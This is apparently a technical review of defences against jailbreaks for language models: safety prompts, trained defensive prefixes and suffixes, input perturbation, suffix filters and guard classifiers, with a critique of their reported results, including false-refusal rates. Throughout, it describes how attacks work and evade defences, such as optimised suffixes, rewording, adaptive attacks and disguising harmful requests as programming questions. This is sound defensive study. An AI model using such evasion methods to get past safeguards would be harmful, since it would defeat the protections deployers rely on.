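Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. The claim about task prompts has better support. They report average gains of 2.0 and 2.2 points for the role prompt, but these averages exclude the reasoning model, while those for the task prompt include it. Across all four test sets, the average changes are −0.6 and −0.9 points for the role prompt and −3.0 and −4.0 for the task prompt, with wide variation between models.

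Their explanation, that examples draw the model's attention away from task instructions, is also doubtful. Both prompts come before the examples, so the examples should affect both equally. The role prompt also includes an instruction to refuse harmful requests, so the comparison isn't really between a role and a task. They tested only one wording of each prompt, so almost any detail of the text could explain the difference. A deployer who wants to add examples should test them with the actual prompt and model.

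### Asking for an explanation first

*Think Before Refusal* is mostly about training, but it begins with a simple prompting test. The test compared the opening of Llama 2's default prompt with a version that also asked the model to explain the question step by step before answering. With the added request, Llama 2 7B answered 94% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 84%. Llama 3 8B rose from 86% to 94%, and Gemma 7B from 52% to 68%. All five models tested improved, and none answered more than 1% of the harmful prompts when asked to explain first.

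This is a large gain for one sentence. A model that has just described a question as being about software is plausibly less likely to refuse it because of a verb. But XSTest's harmful prompts are plain requests, and reasoning may be less helpful against jailbreaks. In Wang and colleagues' test, which used no safety prompt, 75.6% of Qwen3-8B's answers to jailbreaks were safe when it answered directly, compared with 52.0% when it reasoned first. Zhang and colleagues' "internal thoughts" come with an explicit rule to check, which may matter. Explanations also make answers longer and slower, and a deployer has to decide whether users should see them.

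### Two wordings for the Python question

Suppose the company with the help assistant for programmers is choosing between two prompts, written here for illustration. The first is general:

> You are a safe and responsible assistant. Never help with killing, violence, weapons or any other harmful activity.

The second describes the job:

> You answer programming questions. In this setting, words such as "kill" and "execute" usually refer to software. Refuse requests for help with hurting people. First say in one sentence what the user wants to do, then answer or refuse.

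Suppose a user asks, "How do I kill a Python process?" The first prompt lists "killing" first among forbidden things, so a weak model may match the words and refuse. The second prompt gives the likely meaning of "kill" and requires the model to state the user's aim before deciding. After writing "The user wants to stop a running program", the model is more likely to answer.

Both prompts call for refusing the weapon request, and the second adds the reason that the request isn't about programming. An attacker can exploit that reason by presenting the request as a software problem, much as Lei and colleagues disguised their off-topic questions, so the company should include these disguised requests in its harmful test set.

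A general safety prompt doesn't always make a model refuse. Mistral published two models' answers to "How to kill a linux process" with its safe prompt switched on, and both explained the command. The smaller model also warned about unintended consequences and then advised using the command with caution. Users may find such warnings tiresome, but a count of refusals would miss them.

### Telling better judgement from more refusal

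Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful test requests and 5% of harmless ones. With a new safety prompt, it refuses 90% and 27%. The model may have become more cautious about everything without getting any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, even though refusals rose by 30 points for harmful requests and only 22 for harmless ones.

One way to check is to treat the model like a classifier that scores each request and refuses above some cut-off. A prompt can lower the cut-off or move the scores of harmful and harmless requests further apart. (Research on models' internal activity, which the next section describes, points to a general shift towards refusal.) If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between them is

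d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of harmful requests refused, F is the share of harmless requests refused, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. In the example,

without the prompt: d′ = 0.25 − (−1.64) = 1.9

with the prompt: d′ = 1.28 − (−0.61) = 1.9

The prompt has only lowered the cut-off for refusing. If it had raised correct refusals to 90% while holding false refusals to 8%, d′ would have been 2.7, a real improvement in discrimination.

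The bell curves are an assumption, and d′ becomes unstable when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. It therefore helps to test the new prompt against a crude control, such as "If in doubt, refuse". If the crude prompt stops as many harmful requests with no more false refusals, the careful wording has added nothing. XSTest's matched safe and unsafe prompts offer another check.

A safety prompt should be tested on harmful requests that are hard enough to leave room for improvement. Qi and colleagues tested a system prompt that Ray and Bhalani had published in 2024 as a way to reduce false refusals. On Llama 3 8B, false refusals instead rose from 32.6% to 46.4% and refusals of harmful requests fell from 99.3% to 98.7%, so the prompt made both measures worse. On Qwen3-8B, false refusals rose from 14.8% to 22.7% and refusals of harmful requests stayed at about 99.5%. The second result is harder to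 judge because the model already refused nearly all the harmful requests, which left the prompt little to improve. Harder requests, such as jailbreaks, might have shown a benefit.

Wang and colleagues rank prompts by the share of safe answers, so their results can't distinguish a prompt that helps the model recognise jailbreaks from one that makes it refuse more of everything. To find out, a deployer would need to run the same prompts on harmless requests, including some written in jailbreak style. Any filters would need to be on during the test, because the best prompt may depend on them.

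## Training a defensive prefix or suffix

Hand-written safety prompts often make models refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) examined the internal activity of eight open models to find out why, then used their findings to train a better prompt.

### What a safety prompt changes inside a model

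A model may answer a harmful request because it fails to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and a safety prompt could help by making them easier to tell apart. Or the model may distinguish them but answer anyway, in which case the prompt could help by making refusal more likely.

To test these explanations, Zheng and colleagues needed harmful and harmless requests that were otherwise similar. They had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "How to" questions using the same verb, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They dropped pairs whose harmless question GPT-3.5 refused, checked the rest by hand, and kept 100 questions of each kind, with average lengths of 14.0 and 13.8 tokens.

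They put the questions to eight chat models of about 7 billion parameters, without a safety prompt and with each of three: Llama 2's default, Mistral's, and a shortened version of Llama 2's. Each time they recorded the hidden state that the model's last layer produces for the last token of the input, a long list of numbers from which the model computes the first token of its answer. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these lists vary most, and plotting the lists along the first two shows as much of the variation as two dimensions can.

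In these plots, harmful and harmless questions fell into largely separate groups even without a safety prompt. Adding any of the three prompts moved both groups in similar directions, towards the region where the model refused more often, without noticeably widening the gap between them. Zheng and colleagues conclude that safety prompts mainly raise the overall chance of refusal.

The models' answers partly fit this. With Llama 2's default prompt, Vicuna complied with 5% of the harmful questions, down from 21%, and refused 8% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. The discrimination measure d′ from the previous section barely changed, from 3.1 to 3.0. Llama 2 already refused every harmful question without the prompt, so the prompt's only effect was to raise false refusals from 4% to 21%.

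By contrast, the same prompt clearly made refusals better targeted in Orca-2, a model with little safety training. Its compliance with harmful questions fell from 54% to 2%, while false refusals rose only from 0% to 4%. This is consistent with the plots, where harmful questions moved further towards refusal than harmless ones did. A safety prompt may make a model more likely to refuse questions it already recognises as harmful, without improving its ability to recognise them.

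The finding is also based on short, plain questions. A jailbreak disguises the harmful request, so the model's hidden state may not fall as clearly on the harmful side.

### Directed Representation Optimization

If the model already separates the two kinds of request, a better prompt would push them in opposite directions. Zheng and colleagues' method, Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), trains a soft prompt to do this. It has four steps:

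1. Record the hidden states of the 200 questions with no prompt and with each of the three safety prompts. Reduce each hidden state x to its first four principal components, g(x).
2. Sample 20 answers to each input to estimate how often the model refuses it. Fit a logistic regression that predicts refusal from the four components. Its score is f(x) = w · g(x) + b, and the vector w is the "refusal direction".
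3. Convert the words of an ordinary safety prompt into the model's token vectors. These are the starting values of the soft prompt.
4. Keep the model's weights fixed and adjust the soft prompt so that harmful questions move along w and harmless ones move against it.

In the last step, the loss for each question is

−log σ(Δ) if the question is harmful

−log(1 − σ(Δ)) if the question is harmless

where Δ is the score f with the trained prompt minus the score with the original prompt, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by making Δ large and positive for harmful questions and large and negative for harmless ones.

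The loss has two more terms. One has the same form but uses a regression fitted to harmfulness instead of refusal, and removing it made little difference. The other penalises changes to the hidden state outside the four components. Without this penalty, the models' average win rate on ordinary AlpacaEval instructions fell from 63.5% to 52.6%, so training only to move the hidden state along the refusal direction evidently harms other behaviour.

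The table shows the averages over the eight models when training started from Llama 2's default prompt. MaliciousInstruct and AdvBench are collections of harmful requests, and Zheng and colleagues used 100 from each.

| Measure | Default prompt | After DRO |
|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct requests answered | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| AdvBench requests answered | 10.3% | 1.4% |
| AdvBench requests with a jailbreak suffix answered | 13.3% | 3.1% |
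| Harmless questions refused | 7.1% | 2.0% |
| Win rate on ordinary instructions | 62.5% | 63.5% |

Both error rates fell, which adjusting a threshold could not have achieved. Ordinary prompt tuning, which trains the same vectors to make particular answers more likely, did worse on the same 200 questions. With it, the model still answered 6.8% of AdvBench requests, and its win rate fell to 56.3%.

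The averages slightly overstate the method's benefit because one model, an early version of Mistral 7B, improved much more than the others. The share of AdvBench requests it answered fell from 62% to 6%, while the average for the other seven models fell from 2.9% to 0.7%. The 100 harmless questions were new to the models, but Zheng and colleagues produced them in the same way as the training questions, so other harmless requests may show a smaller gain.

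The harmful test sets give better evidence of generality, since AdvBench consists of commands and the training set consists of questions. The evidence on jailbreaks is limited because Zheng and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to the trained prompt. They took suffixes that a search program had optimised against Llama 2 and used them unchanged on all eight models.

Replacing each trained vector with its nearest word turned 18 of the 24 soft prompts back into exactly the text they had started from. The useful changes are too small to express in words. A deployer therefore can't paste the trained prompt in as text, and has to repeat the training for each new model.

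### A general objective

Most other methods train on the model's answers and not on its hidden states. Let p be the added text, x′ a harmful request after an attacker has altered it, and u a harmless request. Training then looks for the p that minimises

(1 − α) × L(refusal | p, x′) + α × L(good answer | p, u)

averaged over the training requests. L(y | p, x) is −log P(y | p, x), where P is the probability that the model gives reply y to request x with p added. It is 0 when the model is certain to give the wanted reply, about 0.7 when the chance is 50%, and 4.6 when it is 1%. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the answers to harmless requests count.

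The attacked request x′ comes from a search for the version of the request that makes a harmful answer most likely with the current p in place. Training alternates between finding an attack that works and changing p to stop it. Machine-learning researchers call this adversarial training and usually apply it to a model's weights.

If α is 0, text that makes the model refuse everything gets a perfect score. The second term is meant to prevent this, but it protects only the kinds of harmless request that the developer includes in training. If those are all plain factual questions, training can still produce text that makes the model refuse the question about killing a Python process.

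Text can't be adjusted by tiny amounts the way soft prompts can, so methods that train text search token by token. They use the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change would affect the loss, to list promising replacements at each position. Then they try a batch of these and keep the best. The resulting text usually looks like gibberish.

### Robust Prompt Optimization

*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) sets α to 0. It trains a 20-token suffix on Llama 2 7B, using 25 harmful instructions from AdvBench and three kinds of jailbreak: machine-optimised suffixes, requests that another language model repeatedly rewords, and hand-written templates. Every 50 training steps, it switches each instruction to the attack that works best against the current suffix.

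They then attached the suffix to other models. The next table shows attack success without and with the suffix. The two middle columns use the same rewording attack, which was part of the training, on two benchmarks. The last column averages four kinds of attack that were not part of the training.

| Model | Rewording attack, JailbreakBench | Rewording attack, HarmBench | Four new attacks, HarmBench |
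|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 82% → 16% | 50.3% → 32.5% | 43.0% → 31.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% → 0% | 9.4% → 5.0% | 4.2% → 2.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% → 6% | 36.3% → 29.4% | 21.1% → 18.0% |
| GPT-4 | 50% → 6% | 33.8% → 31.2% | 14.8% → 13.5% |

The paper's headline result for GPT-4 is the fall from 50% to 6%. On HarmBench, the defensive suffix helped GPT-4 very little against the rewording attack or the four new ones, although it still cut the success of machine-optimised suffixes from 22.3% to 9.0%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to new attacks and new kinds of harmful request, such as copyright violations. New attacks can't be the whole explanation, because the defensive suffix had been trained on the rewording attack and still barely helped against it. The harmful requests or the way of judging answers must matter too.

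The suffix also worked poorly against hand-written jailbreaks. On Vicuna, it cut their success rate only from 79% to 70%, even though the training included such jailbreaks. A simple defence that rephrases the request before the model answers cut the rate to 15%.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the defensive suffix against adaptive attacks. The attack success rate rose only slightly, from 16% to 20% for rewording on Vicuna and from 0% to 1% for machine-optimised attack suffixes. They give a mathematical bound on how well the defence works against unknown attackers. As printed, the bound improves when the unknown attacker is stronger, but they interpret it the opposite way, so the experiments are better evidence of the suffix's effectiveness.

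Zhou and colleagues report that the suffix caused no unnecessary refusals of harmless requests, but they give no count. Conversation scores on MT-Bench, which is marked out of 10, fell from 6.57 to 5.96 for Vicuna and from 9.32 to 9.20 for GPT-4. Some replies to short requests mentioned the strange suffix. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding it only to longer requests, since strong attacks tend to be long.

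### Prompt Adversarial Tuning

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, kept the term for harmless requests. They trained a 15-token prefix on 25 harmful AdvBench requests and 100 harmless questions that people had typed into Bing. They trained against only one kind of attack, a machine-optimised 20-token suffix, and alternated between updating it and updating the prefix.

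On a fixed set of five attacks, average success fell from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna 7B and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama 2 7B. Four of the five attacks were new to the prefix. Mo and colleagues then let attackers who knew the prefix and the model's weights rerun four of the attacks:

| Attack | Vicuna: no defence | Prefix, fixed attack | Prefix, adaptive attack | Llama 2: no defence | Prefix, fixed attack | Prefix, adaptive attack |
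|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-optimised suffix | 92% | 1% | 23% | 36% | 0% | 12% |
| Machine-optimised readable text | 72% | 5% | 37% | 20% | 2% | 9% |
| Rewording by another model | 79% | 1% | 21% | 60% | 1% | 15% |
| Rewording with a branching search | 55% | 2% | 18% | 47% | 1% | 13% |

Adaptive attacks succeeded about ten times as often as the fixed ones. The prefix still cut average attack success by about two thirds compared with an undefended model, which is useful but falls short of the near-total protection seen against the fixed attacks.

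Because the prefix is text, it also works through an interface that accepts only text. Mo and colleagues trained a prefix on two sizes of Vicuna and added it to requests to OpenAI's models. The average success rate of the five fixed attacks fell from 42.2% to 2.6% for GPT-3.5 and from 15.2% to 0.8% for GPT-4. They didn't run adaptive attacks on these models. GPT-3.5's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 64.6 to 60.8.

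Smaller values of α gave lower attack success and worse MMLU scores, as the formula predicts. The only other measure of usefulness was MT-Bench, so the paper doesn't show how often the prefix causes refusals of harmless requests that look harmful.

One of the comparisons looks wrong. In Mo and colleagues' results for Vicuna 7B, each of the five attacks succeeds exactly as often with the hand-written self-reminder as with no defence. Zhang and colleagues had found that a self-reminder had a modest effect on the same model. The advantage of training over careful wording may therefore be smaller than Mo and colleagues' results suggest.

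### Computing a new vector for each request

DRO and the two text methods add the same material to every request. In *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed additions can't adapt to varied requests, and propose a method that computes a new vector for each request.

Obidov and colleagues first find the layer of the main language model where the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests differ most, which is about 62% to 81% of the way through its layers. When a request arrives, the main model processes it up to that layer. A small neural network then reads the hidden state of the last token and outputs one vector. The software inserts this vector at the same layer as if it were an extra token, and the main model continues from there, using the same vector for the whole reply.

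Training changes only the small network. The loss is the same general objective, with one term for refusing harmful requests and another for answering harmless ones. The request passes through the main model only once, and the small network adds little delay.

Obidov and colleagues trained the defence on 50 examples of two kinds of jailbreak, machine-optimised suffixes and hand-written prompts. They tested it on nine types of harmful request, with 230 new examples of each, and on 500 harmless requests that look harmful, such as one from a student who "bombed" a test and wants help with an apology. They also retested the three earlier methods. Each cell below gives the average attack success, then the share of harmless requests that got a proper answer.

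| Model | No defence | Prompt Adversarial Tuning | Robust Prompt Optimization | DRO | Dynamic vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.8% / 94.5% | 5.7% / 75.8% | 2.6% / 70.6% | 1.6% / 92.4% | 0.8% / 97.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 59.5% / 91.5% | 62.1% / 86.8% | 58.0% / 97.6% | 40.1% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 94.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 35.4% / 90.9% | 21.3% / 79.0% | 3.0% / 11.8% | 16.2% / 85.4% | 0.7% / 95.8% |
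| Llama 2 7B | 9.6% / 69.4% | 8.7% / 68.4% | 3.5% / 70.0% | 6.1% / 76.2% | 1.4% / 93.2% |
| OpenChat 7B | 71.2% / 96.5% | 69.3% / 96.2% | 71.4% / 89.2% | 62.9% / 98.0% | 1.0% / 95.6% |

The dynamic vector had the lowest attack success rate on every model and failed on only 2.2% to 6.8% of the harmless requests. On Llama 2, which refuses too much by default, it greatly reduced both rates. MMLU scores stayed within about two points of those of the undefended models.

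To check that their method's results depended on computing a vector for each request, Obidov and colleagues trained a single fixed vector on the same data and inserted it at the same layer. With the fixed vector, attack success was 47.2% on Vicuna and 79.3% on OpenChat, both higher than with no defence.

The comparison with the earlier methods needs more caution. Obidov and colleagues report that Robust Prompt Optimization cut Vicuna 13B's MMLU score from 54.7% to 26.0%, about the score expected from guessing among four options. Zhou and colleagues had reported a fall from 50% to 49% for the same model. Differences in the set-up or in the suffix itself probably explain the discrepancy, and a suffix that ruins ordinary answers would also explain why Vicuna answered only 11.8% of the harmless requests. The retest is still a warning about training with α at 0, because Obidov and colleagues counted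 false refusals and Zhou and colleagues had not.

The claim about unseen attacks is also weaker than it appears. Seven of the nine attack types were new to the small network, but one of these is plain harmful requests and five are other automated searches for a string of tokens. Only the seventh, rewording by another model, is a clearly different kind of attack. The defence did well against it too, with attacks succeeding between 0.4% and 4.4% of the time.

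The small network works much like a classifier, because it can output one sort of vector when the hidden state looks harmful and another when it looks harmless. An attacker might therefore search for wordings whose hidden states look harmless at that layer. Obidov and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's weights, but report no test in which the attacker adapts to the small network. Because adaptive attacks weakened Mo and colleagues' prefix, the figures of around 1% are best read as results for fixed attacks.

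The method also needs more access to the model than any other in this section. The deployer has to read hidden states and insert a vector partway through the model on every request, which a company renting its model through an ordinary API can't do. Each new model needs its own trained network.

### Disturbing the request and voting

Other defences try to disrupt the attack instead of strengthening the model's instructions. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that changing about 10% of the characters in a machine-optimised suffix could bring its success rate below 1%.

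Their method makes N copies of the request and randomly changes q% of the characters in each. The main model answers every copy, and a judge, which can be as simple as a search for certain phrases, labels each answer as jailbroken or not. The system then returns one of the answers with the majority label.

If s is the chance that a single disturbed copy gets a safe answer, the chance that the vote comes out safe is

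Σ C(N, t) × sᵗ × (1 − s)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With 10 copies and s at 80%, the vote is safe 99.4% of the time. With s at 30%, it is safe only 15% of the time, so voting makes things worse. The method depends on attacks that usually fail when a few characters change.

Machine-optimised suffixes usually stop working when a few characters are changed. With only two altered copies of the prompt, their success rate fell from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. With more than six, it fell below 1% on both. But an attack in ordinary language keeps its meaning despite a few typos. The rewording attack's success rate fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only by about half on Vicuna and GPT-4. Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, optimised against a simplified version of the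 defence, and found it no stronger than the ordinary one. A more direct attack might do better.

The defence multiplies the main model's work by N, typically up to 20, and the typing errors also worsen answers to harmless requests. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Mo and colleagues found a larger drop in their own comparison, where Vicuna 7B's MMLU score fell from 51.2 to 39.3. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) makes the same criticism and proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning instead.

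As a remedy, Robey and colleagues suggest answering the original request whenever the vote comes out safe. This restored performance on a test of instruction-following. But as they describe it, an attack that works on the original text and fails on the disturbed copies would get through, so it is hard to see why they found similar protection against jailbreaks.

### Deleting part of the request

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced erase-and-check, which deletes different parts of a request and runs a safety classifier on each resulting version. If the classifier flags any version, the system treats the whole request as harmful.

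Suppose an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request. The system checks the full text, then the text without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d. One of these versions must be the original request. If the classifier flags it, the attack fails, whatever the suffix contains. None of the trained prefixes has this guarantee, but the guarantee covers only added text up to a set length. It doesn't help against a rewording, or against a harmful request that the classifier would miss even without the added text.

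For suffixes, this takes d + 1 calls to the classifier and no extra calls to the main model. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, a 100-token request with up to three inserted tokens has 166,751 possible versions to check. The paper names running time as the method's main limitation. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds that a defence relying on a second language model may have to defend that model as well.

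Each extra check also adds a chance of a false positive. Deleting words from the end of "How do I kill a Python process?" leaves "How do I kill a Python", which seems to be about a snake, and then "How do I kill a". In the paper's results, accuracy on safe prompts falls as more tokens are deleted, especially when Llama 2 is the classifier.

*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) needs much less compute. It uses one small model to split the request into sentence-like segments and another to label each segment as normal or as part of an attack. A few simple rules correct likely mistakes, such as a single flagged segment between two normal ones. The filter then deletes the segments that are still flagged and passes the rest to the main model. The two small models together have about 387 million parameters, and the main model still runs only once.

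The filter leaves the harmful request in place and relies on the main model to refuse it. Khachaturov and Mullins generated 20 suffixes for each harmful request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. With the filter, the success rate fell from 81.1% to 1.8% on Llama 2 and from 18.4% to 3.9% on GPT-4. On GPT-3.5 it fell from 92.1% to 16.9%, although the paper's abstract says below 4%. In one failure, the filter removed the gibberish but left two ordinary words of the suffix, which were enough to get a harmful answer.

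These results are limited evidence of how well the filter handles new attacks. Khachaturov and Mullins trained it on about 70% of a collection of 419,429 suffixes, and the test suffixes came from the same family of generators. The filter reduced the success rate of two variants meant to evade perplexity checks from about 80% to 18% or less on GPT-3.5, but they acknowledge that it may miss any attack without a recognisable suffix.

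The filter can mistakenly delete text from harmless requests. Performance changed by 1.5% or less on three of the five ordinary benchmarks, but fell by 3.0% to 5.1% on the other two, which test common-sense reasoning. The authors warn that unusual phrasing can trigger the filter. Users of a programming assistant often paste error messages and code fragments after a question, and a filter that mistakes these for a suffix would delete the text they need help with.

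## Screening requests with a classifier

An input classifier scores the whole request, unlike a suffix filter, which deletes part of it. The classifier's errors depend on what its developers counted as harmful, which examples they trained it on, and where the deployer sets the threshold.

### From a list of harms to a score

Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, shows how developers build a guard model. Inan and colleagues developed it because older services for moderating online posts didn't distinguish a user asking for something from an assistant providing it, and enforced a policy that customers couldn't change.

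The first step was to list six categories of harm: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Written guidelines for each category distinguish between discussing the subject and encouraging or assisting harm. Criminal planning covers only what doesn't fit the other five categories.

The second step was to collect labelled examples. Inan and colleagues took opening messages from conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness, and had a Llama model write a mix of helpful answers and refusals. Meta's testers then labelled each message and each answer separately, as safe or unsafe and by type of harm. Of the 13,997 messages, 7,228 were safe and 3,915 involved criminal planning, but only 89 involved self-harm. The researchers held back a quarter of the messages for evaluation, which would include about 22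 of those involving self-harm. Even if the classifier had caught all 22, its true miss rate on such messages could be as high as 13%.

Training took only 500 steps on one machine, roughly a single pass through the data. Llama Guard produces a single score, but many moderation services give a separate score for each type of harm. To compare the two, Inan and colleagues reduced a service's scores to one:

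score = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

where each s is the score for one type of harm. A request counts as harmful if any one of its scores is high enough, so every added category is another chance of a false flag. If ten categories each wrongly flag 0.2% of harmless requests, the total could reach 2%. With Llama Guard, a deployer can leave out categories that don't matter, and can add new ones by describing them, with two to four examples of each that include harmless near misses.

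### Current guard models

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares more than a dozen guard models. Meta's Llama Guard 4, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's hosted moderation service, omni-moderation, each have a built-in definition of harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a written policy from the deployer and reasons about whether the request violates it. The company with the programming assistant could state in its policy that "kill" usually refers to software, without retraining the model.

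Artificial Analysis carried out the comparison "in partnership with NVIDIA", which makes several of the guard models tested, but says it did the analysis independently. It ran every model on 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardMix's test set and 450 from XSTest. For each model it reports recall and specificity (the share of harmless requests let through, or 1 minus the false-positive rate). It concludes that no single guard is best, and suggests favouring specificity for consumer chat and recall for clinical tools or child safety.

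The headline ranking averages F1 over the three test sets with equal weight, so one XSTest prompt counts about 11 times as much as one ToxicChat prompt. The ToxicChat results are more relevant to a deployer whose traffic resembles that set. The latency figures come from 450 prompts sent one at a time, so they are a poor guide to latency on a busy server. Artificial Analysis ran the other models on its own machines but used omni-moderation through OpenAI's API, so its latency is only roughly comparable with theirs.

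*Safety-Flag* (2026) gives error rates for four somewhat older guards, averaged over several benchmarks. The last column adds d′ (the measure of discrimination from the section on safety prompts), calculated from those averages.

| Classifier | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 3.8% | 50.2% | 1.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 2.1 |
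| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 2.4 |
| Aegis 7B (Nvidia) | 18.7% | 16.7% | 1.9 |
| General-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 1.4 |

ShieldGemma and Aegis separate harmful from harmless items about equally well, but ShieldGemma misses half of the harmful items and Aegis flags almost a fifth of the harmless ones. Changing either one's threshold would probably make it perform much like the other. WildGuard looks better than both. If its threshold were strict enough to flag only 4.8% of harmless items, as Llama Guard 3 does, it would miss about 25% of harmful ones, provided the bell-curve assumption behind d′ holds. Some of these benchmarks overlap with a guard's training data, which may inflate WildGuard's results.

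A newer version isn't always an improvement. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, reprint another team's XSTest results for Llama Guard 3 and 4 as precision and recall. Since

false flags = harmful requests caught × (1 ÷ precision − 1)

the figures imply that Llama Guard 3 flagged 8 of the 250 safe prompts and missed 40 of the 200 unsafe ones, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 17 and missed 45. Chance could account for these differences, but they give no sign of progress.

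Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard remain common baselines. On English prompts, *Exstill* (2026) reports F1 scores of 75.8 for Llama Guard 4, 86.3 for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard and 89.9 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. But Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as "how to kill a mosquito". *Exstill* promotes its own guard models, which may have influenced its choice of tests, but *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports the same weakness in WildGuard, which flagged about 23% of PHTest.

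A guard's detection rate can also vary widely between types of harm, which an overall score doesn't show. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested guards on 100 harmful request-and-answer pairs in each of 11 categories. Llama Guard 4 detected between 42% and 87% of them, depending on the category, and omni-moderation between 38% and 95%. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the detection rates were 77% for Llama Guard 4, 88% for omni-moderation and 100% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in its strict setting. The guards could read the answers as well as the requests, so their detection rates on requests alone may be lower.

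### Harm classifiers and jailbreak detectors

A harm classifier estimates whether a user is asking for harmful help, while a jailbreak detector estimates whether the text is an attempt to get around the model's rules, whatever its subject. A plainly worded request for help making a weapon is harmful but isn't a jailbreak. A user might also put a harmless request for a story inside a jailbreak template copied from the internet.

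Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a tiny jailbreak detector, with versions of 22 million and 86 million parameters. Islam and colleagues list it among harm classifiers, with F1 scores of 7.7 and 8.5 on AEGIS2.0, Nvidia's collection of harmful and harmless prompts. The two versions reach 32.9 and 41.2 on WildGuardMix, where many prompts are jailbreaks. These scores are very little evidence of how well Prompt Guard 2 detects jailbreaks, but they show that a deployer can't use it as the only filter, because plain harmful requests will get through.

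Jailbreak detectors need a separate test set of harmless requests that use the style or vocabulary of an attack. On WildJailbreak, AprielGuard, a recent guard, caught 96% of harmful jailbreaks but flagged 31% of the harmless requests written in the same style. ARBITER, which Islam and colleagues propose, also caught 96% but flagged only 7.6%. However, ARBITER was trained on WildGuardMix, whose jailbreak-style prompts came from the same process as WildJailbreak's, although Islam and colleagues call the test out-of-domain. *Safety Reconstructed* used NotInject, a set of harmless requests containing words typical of prompt injection. Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and IBM's Granite guard flagged more of the requests that contained more of these words.

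A deployer can run both kinds of detector and act if either one flags the request. This reduces misses only to the extent that the two detectors miss different requests, while the number of false flags is nearly the sum of what each would produce alone.

### Reasoning and retrieval

Most guards give a verdict immediately, but some write out their reasoning first. ARBITER writes up to 24 tokens arguing for the strongest harmless reading of a request, up to 24 for the strongest harmful reading, and up to 40 comparing them. For "How do I kill a Python process?", the harmless reading is that the user wants to stop a program. A harmful reading would require "Python" to mean the snake, which the word "process" makes very unlikely.

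Islam and colleagues built ARBITER from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which generated its own training examples of this reasoning. They also changed the training loss. Ordinary training averages the loss over every output token, so a long passage of reasoning outweighs the one-word verdict. They instead average the loss over each part of the output separately, then add the averages with extra weight on the verdict.

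They tested the two changes with three training sets and three test sets. Averaging F1 over the nine combinations gives:

| Training loss | No reasoning | Ordinary reasoning | Two readings compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3 | 69.7 | 73.4 |
| Weighted by part | not tested | 78.9 | 79.9 |

With the ordinary loss, both kinds of reasoning made the classifier worse. The full method beats a guard without reasoning by 1.5 points, but nobody knows how a guard without reasoning would perform with the better loss, so reasoning may contribute little to the improvement. ARBITER also took 0.664 seconds per request, ten times as long as the version without reasoning.

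Still, ARBITER rarely flags harmless requests that look harmful. On XSTest, it flagged 4.8% of the safe prompts and caught 97% of the unsafe ones. It also names the words in a request that led to an "unsafe" verdict, which could help a deployer investigate complaints. Its written reasoning is less reliable. Two people checked 200 examples and found that its comparison of the two readings supported the final verdict only about 85% of the time.

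Other work casts doubt on the need for written reasoning. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a small classifier with no reasoning performed about as well as a far larger guard that reasons. The paper argues that either current benchmarks are too easy for reasoning to improve scores, or nobody has shown that moderation needs it. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trained a guard to imitate ARBITER using internal vectors instead of written text. The new guard scored higher than ARBITER in six of nine tests, so reasoning may be more useful in training than when a request arrives.

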